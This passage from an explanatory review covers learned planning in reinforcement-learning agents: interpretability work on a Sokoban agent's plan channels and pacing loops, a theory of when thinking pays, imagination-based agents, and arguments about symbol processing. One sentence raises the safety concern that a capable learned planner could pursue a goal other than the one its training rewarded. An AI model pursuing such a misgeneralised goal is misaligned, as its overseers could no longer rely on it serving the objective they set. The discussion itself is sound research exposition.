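The agent had also found a way to get such time for itself. It lost 0.1 points for every step, yet it often walked in a small loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these loops in the medium levels, most beginning within the first five steps. They suspected that the agent was pacing to give itself time to finish planning, and they tested this in several ways.

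The agent's plan was worse than usual when a loop began. Its F1 score, which drops both when a probe misses moves and when it predicts moves that never happen, was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at comparable moments elsewhere. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. Forcing the agent to think for six steps before it moved removed about three quarters of the early loops.

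Replacing the loops with waiting gives the most direct evidence. Just before the agent would have started a loop, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent 30 or more steps following the path it would have taken after the loop. So the loops mattered mainly for the time they gave the agent. The researchers also retrained the agent with an option to wait that carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent waited instead of looping, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some loops may still be accidents.

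Pacing resembles thinking as Hanna and Corrado define it, since the agent gives up a little reward now for a better course of action later. The match is inexact because each step of a loop also moves the agent in its environment.

### How a path grows, fails and gives way

Probes can show that a plan exists, but not how the network makes one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the 2024 agent's weights and worked out much of how it makes plans. They found that probes were unnecessary, because single channels already hold the planned moves. In a push-right channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square.

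Of the 96 channels, 59 are path channels, which hold the future moves of boxes, the agent, or both. The other 37 include channels that mark where objects are, channels that pick out the next action, and 21 channels that the researchers could not interpret.

A small board shows how the parts work together. B is the box, T is the target, # is a wall and a dot is an empty square. Walls also surround the board.

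```
     a  b  c  d
1    .  .  .  .
2    .  B  .  .
3    .  .  #  .
4    .  #  #  T
```

The solution is to push the box right twice and then down twice. Pushing it down first would make the level unsolvable, because on b3 the box would have walls below it and to its right, and the agent could never get behind it to push it out. The following simplified account of how the network avoids this covers only pushes to the right and down, and its numbers are invented.

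The path forms from both the box and the target. Some kernels respond to the box and put positive values on b2 in the push-right and push-down channels. Others respond to the target and put a positive value on d3 in the push-down channel, because a box pushed down from d3 lands on the target. Suppose b2 now holds 0.6 for down, which is the fatal push, and 0.5 for right.

The recurrent weights then extend each path square by square. Forward kernels copy a value in the direction of the push, so push-down spreads from b2 to b3 and push-right spreads from b2 to c2. Backward kernels copy it the opposite way, so push-down spreads from d3 up to d2. A path can also turn when a kernel passes a value from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels are weaker, so the network tends to extend a path straight until it cannot.

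The downward path now meets the wall at b4. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the backward kernels spread these the same way they spread positive values from a target. The negative value moves from b4 to b3 and then to b2. A right turn at b3 also fails, because c3 is a wall. At b2, the value for down drops from 0.6 to, say, 0.2.

Meanwhile, the two good halves have met, because pushing right from c2 moves the box to d2, where the path from the target begins. The halves now strengthen each other, and the value for right at b2 rises to perhaps 0.7. The push-right and push-down channels also inhibit each other on the same square, so the stronger one suppresses the weaker, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Right suppresses what remains of down, and the agent walks to a2 and pushes the box right.

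Taufeeque and colleagues observed the real network doing this on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing back from the target went straight past a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value spread back along the path, which then took the other branch at the junction and joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at that wall to be positive, the network's path went through the wall.

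They repeated this kind of change on moments from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive preserved that part of the plan in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 49% for channels that hold moves about to happen. The lower figure is partly expected, because negative values in the short-range channels also serve other purposes, such as resolving competition between directions.

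The network also uses its long-range and short-range channels to handle cases where one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross the same square going down. It keeps the later move in a long-range channel, where it does not compete with the earlier move, and passes it to a short-range channel after the first box has gone through.

To test how much the agent depends on the path channels, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from the past and let the network recompute them from the current board alone. The share of medium levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also erased only 37 path channels, chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3%. The drop therefore comes mostly from losing the plan the agent has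 been building, and not just from losing memory.

The same kinds of channels and kernels appeared in four more agents that started from different random weights. In the most closely studied agent, the winner-takes-all pattern was in place after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The network was trained without a built-in model of the game, but it learned part of one, since its kernels together encode where a push will move a box and where it cannot.

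This mechanism explains how the network finds a route for a box, but much of the difficulty of Sokoban lies in choosing which box to move when. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet say how it decides to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the plan for no reason they can identify.

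### Whether this is search

The two groups disagreed about what the agent was doing. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not perform this explicit kind of search. They had trained a probe to find the value of a plan, without success. Levels that needed more thinking steps also did not tend to be those where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. They saw the agent replace one plan with another but found no sign that it held two at once and compared them.

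Bush and colleagues thought the agent evaluated its plans. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed a blocked route straight to a target, then changed to a longer route that worked. In others, the agent reassigned its boxes to different targets. Plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, which the researchers compared to a parallel, bidirectional search. But they had picked out these examples and interpreted them by eye.

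The bidirectional pattern is also easy to miss. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans. The teams had no internet access and were not given the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-authored. On average, they recovered 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings, mostly those about what probes can read, but they did not discover that the agent plans from both ends. Their models may have been trained on the paper, which would weaken this as an independent check. But memory alone was evidently not enough, since other systems built on similar models recovered at most about a fifth of the findings.

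Researchers studying path channels have since settled much of the dispute. They found the growth from both ends in the weights themselves and showed that rival paths exist side by side. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at the first tick, and one had suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active.

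The network lacks a good estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path values work somewhat like one, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But in one of their experiments, they started the network with two incomplete paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer path, even though every step reduces the reward. When three squares were missing from the longer path, the network chose the shorter one. The network favours the path that connects first, which in normal play is usually the shorter one.

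The DRC's process does not quite meet the 2024 definition of search, because nothing ranks whole plans by their value. But that definition is stricter than ordinary usage. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest search algorithms, also stops at the first route that connects and never gives a plan a value. The DRC extends several partial routes, rejects those that fail and acts on one that works, so "search" is a reasonable name for this process. It also meets the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues proposed. Their weakest claim was that the agent evaluates its plans, and the pruning mechanism now supports it.

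The mismatch between the reward and what the network favours is harmless here, but it illustrates why learned planning concerns safety researchers. A capable agent could plan effectively towards a goal other than the one its training was meant to reward.

### How far the result reaches

The main objection is that the DRC's design made planning easier to learn. A push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares and works the same way everywhere on the board. The network's kernels also read only neighbouring squares and work the same way everywhere. The designers did not build in planning, but they gave the network a hidden state laid out like the board, on which it could represent plans. When Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTM with a recurrent network whose hidden state is a plain list of numbers, the agent solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. A smaller network of this type also gained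 nothing from extra thinking steps. Shibata's networks are of this type too, so the DRC results do not show that he overlooked planning in his own agents.

Recurrence may not be essential for planning. Both Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study found signs of planning in a ResNet, a deep network that carries no information from one step to the next. Its many layers perform a long sequence of computations within each step, which can apparently substitute partly for recurrence.

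Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, measured this trade-off. They trained Sokoban agents that ran through their layers only once per step, with or without a hidden state carried between steps, and gave both kinds about the same amount of computation. Performance stopped improving at two to four layers for agents with a carried state, while agents without one needed eight or more layers and still did worse. The researchers also used Bush and colleagues' probes to compare two recurrent agents. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at the start of a level than the two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps and performed almost as well. A recurrent agent can therefore spread its planning over time, although these agents also received a new observation at every step.

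In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, instead of a DRC. The agent applies one block of layers to the same observation repeatedly, up to 16 times in training, and stops when its choice of action settles. In Sokoban, it succeeded about twice as often as a transformer with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many parameters.

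The agent's plans improved with each loop, especially for the near future. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, a probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push, from 30% to 45% for the fourth push, and only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth push. Even 30% was well above the 16% that a probe reached from the input alone, so the network represented the distant future roughly and mostly refined the next few moves as it looped. In the levels it solved, the agent averaged about six loops when one push remained and more than ten when 19 remained. In the levels it failed, the number of loops was not clearly related to difficulty.

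The block moves its hidden state towards a fixed point, which is the convergence that Shibata sees as the obstacle. Yet the states along the way are useful, because each board gives the network a different fixed point. A network that converges can evidently carry out a multi-step computation, provided that the problem determines the fixed point and the network takes several steps to reach it. It cannot continue the computation after it converges, and this agent also retains nothing from one action to the next.

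Rusch and colleagues also trained their agent on the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, where it did well, and on 20 simulated robot tasks, where it roughly matched the larger transformer. They looked for plans inside the network only in Sokoban, so the other results show that looping helps but not that it produces planning. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that played Mini PacMan, a maze game, but this game is also played on a grid. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

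The closest thing to such a test had a less encouraging result. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained a plain recurrent network of 512 units to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares, where it had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to explore in widening loops and later to return directly to places where it had found food. A simple decoder could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state with better than chance accuracy.

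Simmons-Edler and colleagues present this as planning-like behaviour that emerged without a model of the world. But besides rewarding the agent, they trained it to report its current position relative to its starting point. When they removed this extra task, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agent performed worse in large worlds, though not in small ones. Even with the extra task, being able to predict the agent's future position is weaker evidence than finding a plan, because an agent that follows habitual routes is also predictable. In the setting least like Sokoban, reward alone did not teach a plain recurrent network even to track its own position.

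## The case that thinking pays only when an agent already has skills to call on

The Sokoban agent was built to run three internal ticks before every move, so it never had to decide whether to use them. Hanna and Corrado study an agent that must choose at each step whether to think or act. They use a simple mathematical model to examine when model-free learning would lead such an agent to think.

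### The thought MDP

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the environment has a state s and a policy specifies how the agent chooses an action in each state. Hanna and Corrado extend this to a thought MDP by giving the agent its own thought state, τ, and a set of thought actions that change it. The policy then depends on both s and τ.

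At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action, which changes only the environment state s and may bring a reward, or a thought action, which changes only the thought state τ and brings no reward. The same discount factor γ applies to both, so every thought action slightly reduces the value of later rewards. An agent with two thought states in effect contains two sub-policies, since it may behave differently in the same environment state depending on τ. A thought action switches between them.

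Hanna and Corrado make four simplifying assumptions. First, a thought action always has the same effect in the same situation, as when a language model adds a given word to its text. Second, rewards are never negative, because an agent facing a penalty could otherwise delay it by thinking forever. Third, the agent can reach some positive reward from every state, because otherwise it might have no reason to prefer acting to thinking. Fourth, the environment waits while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a board game but not for driving.

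### Why a perfect agent never thinks

Under these assumptions, an optimal policy takes no thought actions. Suppose an optimal policy did take k thought actions in some state before acting. The environment doesn't change during those steps and gives no reward, so the value at the start is only γ^k times the value at the moment of acting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and two thoughts, that is 81%. But nothing in the environment depends on the thought state, so the agent could get the full value by taking the same actions immediately, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal.

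Thinking can still help an agent that has not finished learning. To show this, Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised procedure that nearly all model-free methods approximate. It repeatedly computes the value of every state under the current policy, then changes the policy in each state to the action with the highest value, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards.

Suppose that the agent currently acts when it is in thought state τ, and that a thought action would take it to τ′. That thought is worth γ × v(s, τ′), where v is the value under the current policy. Policy iteration selects it only if it beats every ordinary action, including the agent's present choice, which is worth v(s, τ). So

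v(s, τ) < γ × v(s, τ′) < v(s, τ′).

The thought must therefore lead to a thought state with a higher value. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value must be more than 11% higher to make up for the lost step. If the agent takes several thoughts in a row, it stops when one more would not raise the value enough to offset the delay. Most planning algorithms have no such rule for when to stop.

A chain of thoughts can form even when only its last state is useful. Suppose that thinking can take an agent from thought state A to B and from B to C, and that the agent behaves well only in C. In the first round of policy iteration, the agent learns to go from B to C, which raises the value of B. In the second round, it learns to go from A to B. This produces the kind of multi-step internal transition Shibata was looking for. Policy iteration builds the chain easily because it evaluates every option in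 every state, whereas a real agent would have to find the chain by chance.

The theorem nearly restates the definition of policy improvement. It is useful because it shifts attention from the learning method to the policy the agent starts with. If an agent behaves equally badly in all its thought states, it has no reason to move between them.

### A corridor, round by round

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten squares and a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. In the first, it initially always moves left, away from the reward, and in the second it always moves right. Suppose the agent is in the first thought state, five moves from the reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

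| What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|
| Follows the bad sub-policy | 0 |
| Moves right once, then follows the bad sub-policy | 0 |
| Thinks, then moves right five times | 0.9^5 = 0.590 |
| Moves right five times at once | 0.9^4 = 0.656 |

The best option is to move right at once, but policy iteration cannot find it in the first round. It evaluates one change at a time, and a single move to the right has no value if the agent then turns back. So the agent learns to think first.

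Next to the goal, however, moving right earns the reward immediately and is worth 1, while thinking first is worth 0.9, so the agent learns to move directly. In the second round, moving right from one square further back leads to a square where the agent already moves directly, so it is worth 0.9, compared with 0.81 for thinking first. Direct movement spreads back by one square per round and reaches the square five moves from the goal in the fifth round. In Hanna and Corrado's own run, after four rounds the agent moved directly near the goal and still thought first far from it. After ten rounds it no longer thought at all.

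So thinking appears early and disappears as learning completes. It sped up learning because the agent could use a sub-policy it already had. From five moves away, the agent had a working route to the goal after one round instead of five.

### Finding the useful thought by chance

An agent that learns from experience can only learn from what it happens to try. Hanna and Corrado therefore also consider tasks in which the only reward is for reaching a goal. Let p_0 be the agent's chance of reaching the goal if it stays in its starting thought state, and p_1 its chance from another thought state. Let p_c be the chance that it takes the thought that leads there. Thinking makes the goal easier to find if

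p_c × p_1 > p_0.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 1% of episodes without thinking and in 20% from the better thought state. If it takes the right thought 10% of the time, it succeeds in about 2% of episodes (10% × 20%), twice as often as without thinking. If it takes that thought only 3% of the time, the product is 0.6%, below the original 1%, and thinking does not help. Strictly, the three probabilities are lower bounds, and the result concerns an upper limit on how hard the task is to learn, so it does not guarantee that a particular agent will learn faster.

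The agent thus needs both a useful skill and some tendency to call on it before reward has taught the agent to do so. This suggests an explanation for Shibata's results that does not involve chaos. His agents generally began a task with untrained weights, so they had no skills to call on when thinking. His robot experiment is consistent with this explanation, since the network that produced the sounds first had to learn to drive.

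### A gridworld with three letters

Hanna and Corrado tested the idea in a five-by-five grid where an agent could move or output one of three letters. The letters had no effect on the grid, but each stood for a task. A meant going to the lower right corner, B meant going to the upper left, and C meant going to the lower right and then the upper left.

Hanna and Corrado first trained a network to imitate a scripted agent that did only A and B. At each step, the scripted agent had a one in four chance of outputting a new letter at random, then headed for the matching corner. The trained network wandered between the two corners, changing direction whenever it output a different letter. They then rewarded it only for completing C, which it had never seen. They compared four agents, with and without the earlier training, and with and without the ability to output letters.

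The two agents without earlier training learned nothing, because they never found the reward. The pretrained agent with letters learned by far the fastest. Thought actions made up about 30% of its steps at first, then fell and settled at about 15%, roughly the share that two thoughts would make up in the shortest solution of 14 steps. The researchers watched a trained agent output A, go to the lower right, output B and go to the upper left.

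The pretrained agent without letters also learned, but much more slowly. It used ordinary moves instead of letters to trigger its skills, and these were harder to discover. After two or three moves down in a row, for instance, the network tended to keep going towards the lower right corner.

This supports the claim about skills, but the test favored that claim. Before the reward training, Hanna and Corrado checked that forcing the network to output A at the start and B at the first corner raised its chance of success. When they also blocked all other letters, it succeeded almost every time. The agent therefore only had to learn which two letters to output and when. Each thought was a single step, with many moves between thoughts, so the agent did not learn a chain of internal transitions. The network was a transformer that could attend to the whole episode, so it did not have to carry the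 thought forward in a hidden state.

### Addition with the working filled in

Hanna and Corrado also checked whether language models meet the condition in their theorem. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. In one version, the models had to answer immediately. In the other, the prompt first worked through most of the addition, replacing the first two numbers with their sum, 8599, then the first three with 13536, and then the first four with 20018.

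Every model did better with the longer prompt, by 28 to 94 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from 5.1% to 96.1%, and Llama-2-7b went from 0% to 48.8%.

However, the prompt supplied the correct partial sums, so the model only had to add 20018 and 6850, which is much easier. The experiment shows that a model does better when its thought state contains the right working, so v(s, τ′) is greater than v(s, τ). It does not show how often the model would produce that working itself, which is p_c in the exploration condition. Hanna and Corrado did not train the models by reward, though they note that others have done so and seen reasoning develop.

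### Agents with a built-in way to imagine

Some researchers have given agents a more substantial thought action than a letter. In this action, called imagining, the agent tries out a move in a model of the environment before making it. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from DeepMind. The agent piloted a spaceship to its mothership past five planets whose gravity bent the ship's path. A manager network chose at each point whether to act or imagine. A second network proposed the thruster burn, a third predicted the outcome, and a memory network collected the results for later decisions.

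The more moves the agent could imagine, the better it flew. Pascanu and colleagues then penalised it for each imagined move. As the penalty rose, the agent imagined less, until it stopped altogether, and its flying became worse. Only the manager learned by trial and error. The network that chose the burns learned from error signals passed back through the predictive model, which gave it far more guidance than a reward does. Still, the manager behaved as the thought MDP would lead one to expect, since it thought only as much as was worthwhile given the penalty.

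*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gave its agent 19 imagined steps before every real one. The agent chose which moves to imagine and when to return to the current position and start again. Hanna and Corrado point out that it learned how to think but not when, because the number of steps was fixed. After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, while the same learning algorithm without imagined steps solved 56.7%. The DRC agent did almost as well as Thinker without a separate model, solving 93% at the same stage.

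Chung and colleagues' agent normally received predicted outcomes, summaries of how its imagined sequences had turned out, and suggestions from a base policy, a network that proposed moves and estimated values without planning. An agent with memory could manage without the summaries, but in a control experiment it failed to learn when the researchers also removed the base policy and its values. They concluded that an agent may need some rule of thumb before it can learn to plan, which is close to Hanna and Corrado's conclusion.

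### A recurrent agent that chooses when to think

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes the agent closest to the one Shibata had in mind. The agent is a recurrent network of 100 units that navigates small mazes. Each maze has 16 squares, and an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. In each episode of 20 simulated seconds, the agent first has to find a hidden goal. Each time it reaches the goal, it is moved to a random square, and it has to return as many times as it can before the episode ends.

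At every step, the agent either moves, which takes 400 milliseconds, or performs a rollout, which takes 120. In a rollout, it simulates up to eight moves drawn from its own policy and predicts where each would lead. The network then receives the simulated moves as extra input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal. A rollout gives the agent no new information, and it takes time that the agent could have spent moving.

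After training, about 30% of the agent's steps were rollouts. To see whether these helped, Jensen and colleagues made it perform a set number of them before it returned to the goal. The agent needed fewer moves the more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15. The benefit was much smaller when they withheld the rollouts' results, so the agent was using what it had imagined and not just the extra computation. It was more likely to take the first imagined move after a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely after one that failed.

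The agent collected fewer rewards when the researchers forbade rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but moved them to random times. It had therefore learned from reward when to think.

Jensen and colleagues compared the agent with 94 people who played the same game online. They estimated each person's thinking time by adjusting for how long that person took to respond when the screen showed the best route. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of each trip, and the agent performed more rollouts in the same situations. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the agent's probability of a rollout was 0.19 on average. But thinking time correlated more strongly with distance to the goal, at 0.27. When the researchers controlled for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.07, so it predicted little of the remaining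 variation.

A rollout counts as a multi-step internal transition because no new observation from the maze drives it. The designers built the loop that turns each prediction into the next input, and they trained the predictions on the correct answers, so reward taught the agent only when to start a rollout and how to use the result. Rollouts were useful because the agent's policy was already good enough to imagine sensible routes, even though training did not directly encourage informative ones. This again fits the view that thinking draws on existing skill.

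### Does thinking have to fade?

In the corridor, the agent stops thinking once it has learned what to do everywhere. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) observed the same thing in a less abstract setting. Their agent chose between a network that reacted immediately and a slower planner that searched an accurate model. The network had learned to imitate the planner on only half of the 20 tasks in each environment. The agent used four copies of the network and treated uncertainty in their combined answer as a sign that the network might be unreliable.

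The agent learned to plan where the fast network was weak. In a small box-pushing puzzle, it used an average of 24 units of time per episode, compared with 133 for an agent that always reacted and 45 for one that used the best fixed amount of planning. When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the agent planned less. They then let the fast network keep learning from the planner's moves in three environments. In all three, the network's learned reactions gradually replaced planning, until the agent stopped planning altogether.

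But 20 tasks are few enough for a network to memorize. The proof that a perfect agent never thinks assumes that its policy can store the right action for every situation. A small network may lack the capacity to do this, and an agent that keeps meeting new tasks may never have enough experience to learn all the right actions. Hanna and Corrado acknowledge that limited capacity could make thinking more useful, and Labiosa and Hanna leave open what would happen if the fast network could not master every task or forgot some of them.

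In their maze experiment, Jensen and colleagues drew eight million training episodes from about 270 million possible mazes, so most test mazes were new to the agent. Rollouts became less frequent during training, as the theory predicts, but they did not disappear, and smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones. The networks ranged only from 60 to 100 units, and longer training might have reduced the rollouts further. Even so, the prediction that thinking fades seems to apply mainly to agents that can master every task they will face.

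### The price of a thought

The argument also depends on how long a thought takes. Hanna and Corrado discount a thought as much as a move, but they note that a thought taking one tenth of the time could have a discount factor of γ^(1/10). With γ at 0.9, that is about 0.99, so a thought would be worthwhile if it raised the value by a little over 1%, instead of 11%.

The proof fails if thinking carries no penalty, because the agent then gains nothing by skipping it. The DRC's internal ticks carry no penalty because they do not delay the reward. Bush and colleagues found that extra ticks improve its plans, and nothing in its training would discourage it from using the ones it has. Chung and colleagues deliberately removed the penalty by setting the discount so that 19 imagined steps and one real step together counted as a single ordinary step. Their agent still benefited from imagining at the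 end of training.

The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied sometimes gave up reward for time to think by pacing in loops. In an environment that does not wait, an agent could lose much more, because its situation may get worse while it thinks. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) applies the same reasoning to agents based on language models, which should make a new plan only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. In its experiments, delay does effectively no harm because the games pause for the agent's turn. How much an agent thinks therefore depends partly on how its designers handle time.

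### Where the thoughts come from

Hanna and Corrado do not explain how an agent acquires thought states, or sub-policies worth switching to. They suggest that it needs training on many tasks and some way to change its own internal state, and they describe the gridworld as only a proof of concept. In the experiments above, people supplied the means of thinking, whether letters, a way to imagine moves or a ready-made planner. The closest to an exception is the gridworld agent without letters, which found that it could use a few moves in one direction as a cue. This worked only because the agent had already learned skills that the cue could trigger.

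A plain recurrent network has no separate thought actions. Its hidden state changes at every step, even when the agent moves, so the agent can think and act at the same time. Hanna and Corrado mention a version of their model that allows this but do not analyse it. Thinking in that version would not use up a step, so the argument about delay would no longer apply. The agent would still gain nothing from changing its thought state unless it behaved better in the new one, so it would still need a useful skill to call on.

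## The case that symbol processing needs built-in structure

An agent can have a useful skill and know when to use it, yet be unable to apply it to anything new. In Hanna and Corrado's gridworld, the agent only had to combine two trips it already knew. Symbol processing demands more, because the same rule must work no matter what fills each role. On the fourth view, this is possible only if designers build in some structure.

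### Thoughts that come in families

The argument was first made about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) opposed the increasingly popular idea that the mind is a network of simple units that does not operate on symbols. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and called this systematicity. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book lacks it, because they can memorise one sentence without knowing how to say another that uses the same words.

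Their explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Suppose instead that a network represents the first thought with three units, one each for "John as the one who loves", "loves" and "the girl as the one loved". The second thought needs a unit for "the girl as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one loved". A network could have the first three units without having these two.

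The same goes for inference. Anyone who can infer from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store can also do so when the sentence lists three or four people. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can have all these abilities. But one could just as easily build a network that draws the conclusion from lists of three or five people and not from lists of two or four. They object that nothing in a network's design rules out such gaps, which human minds do not have.

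This argument is about what explains human thought, and it does not show that an agent could never learn to be systematic. If training reliably made an agent systematic, its designers would not need an architecture that guaranteed it.

### A rule that stops at the edge of its examples

Marcus (2001), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, gives a reason to doubt that training will close them. He asks what should replace the question mark here:

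| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only inputs ending in 0. When given 1111, the network generally answered 1110, while people generally answer 1111. The network's answer also fits the training data, since every example ends in 0, but the network has not learned the rule "copy the input" as people understand it.

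The cause lies in how the network learns. Backpropagation changes each connection by

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error signal of 0.5, a connection from an input unit whose activity is 1 changes by 0.05. The last input unit is always at 0, so its connections never change. The last output unit learns only from its own errors, and since its correct answer is always 0, it learns to stay off. The other three output units learn to copy their inputs, but their training does not teach the fourth to do the same. Hidden units shared by all the outputs do not solve the problem, because each output must still learn separately how to use them.

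A lack of training on the last unit does not fully explain the failure. Marcus trained another network to copy or invert a pattern, depending on an extra input. He trained it to invert all 16 patterns, so the last unit was often on, but to copy only patterns that ended in 0. The network still could not copy 1111.

A recurrent network had the same difficulty with words. After training on "a rose is a rose" and the same sentence about two other flowers, it could not complete "a blicket is a …". It still failed when Marcus first trained it on other sentences containing "blicket". Seven-month-old infants, by contrast, seem to pick up such patterns quickly. After hearing two minutes of strings like "ga na ga", they paid more attention to strings of new syllables that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it.

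These failures depend on how the network receives its input. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) also concludes that the encoding and the training procedure affect whether an algorithm can extend such a rule to unseen items. Marcus gave each word its own unit. If each word is instead a pattern across many units, a new word may consist entirely of features the network has already been trained on. Marcus notes that a network that uses a single unit for a whole number, with a connection weight of 1, will copy any number.

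Shared features cause a different problem, however. Suppose four words have the codes 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101, and the network holds two words at once by adding their codes. The first and last add up to 1111, but so do the middle two, so the sum doesn't identify which pair the network is holding. The network needs some way to keep track of which features belong to which word.

### Binding by multiplication

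Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed that ordinary patterns of activity can bind roles to fillers. His method gives each role and each filler its own list of numbers, then binds a role to a filler by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which produces a tensor product.

Marcus illustrates it with John as 110 and the role of agent, the one who acts, as 011. Each row below is one of John's three numbers multiplied by the agent list:

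```
0 1 1
0 1 1
0 0 0
```

To represent "John loves the girl", the network must also bind the girl to the role of patient, the one acted on. Let the girl be 101 and the patient role 100. Their product has rows 100, 000 and 100, and adding it to the first grid gives

```
1 1 1
0 1 1
1 0 0
```

Multiplying each row by 011, number by number, and adding up the results within the row recovers the agent. The three rows give 2, 2 and 0. Dividing these by 2, because 011 contains two 1s, gives 110, the code for John. Using 100 instead of 011 gives 101, the code for the girl. "The girl loves John" produces a different grid, with rows 111, 100 and 011, whereas adding the codes for John and the girl would give the same total for both sentences.

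The method works just as well for a filler that was not in the network's training data, since it can multiply any list of numbers. Retrieval is exact here because the lists for the two roles do not overlap. If they did, the list retrieved for the agent would also include a small multiple of the list for the girl.

This shows that a network can represent structured thoughts, but not that it can learn to, because the designer supplies both the multiplication and the lists for the roles. Marcus also points out that a tensor product only represents a binding. A network needs further machinery to apply a rule such as "swap the two", and to keep the binding once the input is gone.

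Marcus prefers registers, stores that keep their contents until something overwrites them. Recurrent networks already have the basic component, since the single unit with w = 2 described earlier holds one bit for as long as it runs. They lack a system for deciding what to write, where to put it and when to read it back. Three designs build in different parts of that system and leave the rest to learning.

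### Storing an address instead of a word

*Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) describes a model based on two parts of the brain. In this model, the prefrontal cortex consists of many small stores, called stripes, that each hold a pattern of activity. The basal ganglia act as gates that control when a stripe takes in a new pattern and when it releases the one it holds.

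The network received three-word sentences such as "Bob ate steak", one word at a time, and then had to output the word that filled each role. Its main feature is indirection, which means storing the location of information instead of the information itself. When "ate" arrives, the network stores it in one of its word stripes, say stripe 2. A separate stripe for the verb role then stores the address "2". When someone later asks for the verb, the verb stripe releases this address, which opens the gate of stripe 2, and the network outputs "ate".

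There were ten words, and any of them could be the agent, the verb or the patient, which makes 1,000 possible sentences. Kriete and colleagues trained the network on only 200 and compared it with three simpler networks. One was a plain recurrent network. The second had stripes that stored words directly, and the third also had gates on what the stripes released. Every network reached at least 95% accuracy on its training sentences, but they differed on new ones:

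| Network | New combinations of words | Words never seen together | Words never seen as patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Direct storage | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Direct storage, gated output | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Stored addresses, gated output | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The second test shows why gated output helps. If "knife" and "tire" never appear in the same sentence during training, a network that responds to everything in memory at once can learn that one excludes the other. Gated output prevents this by releasing one word at a time.

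Only addresses helped with the third test, in which two of the ten words never appeared as the patient during training. A network that stores words directly must learn to represent each word separately in every role. With addresses, the patient stripe holds an address instead of a word, so it doesn't matter which words appeared in that role before. Using "key" in first place after seeing it only in second, as in the cup-and-key example at the start, requires the same ability.

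To answer, the network also follows a short internal chain from role to address to word, but Kriete and colleagues designed that route. The gates learned when to open from a reward signal modelled on the brain's dopamine signals, while a different learning rule trained most of the other connections. Each word came with a label for its role, so the network did not have to work out the roles. The researchers also wired in the connections that carry the addresses and encouraged each role to use its own stripes.

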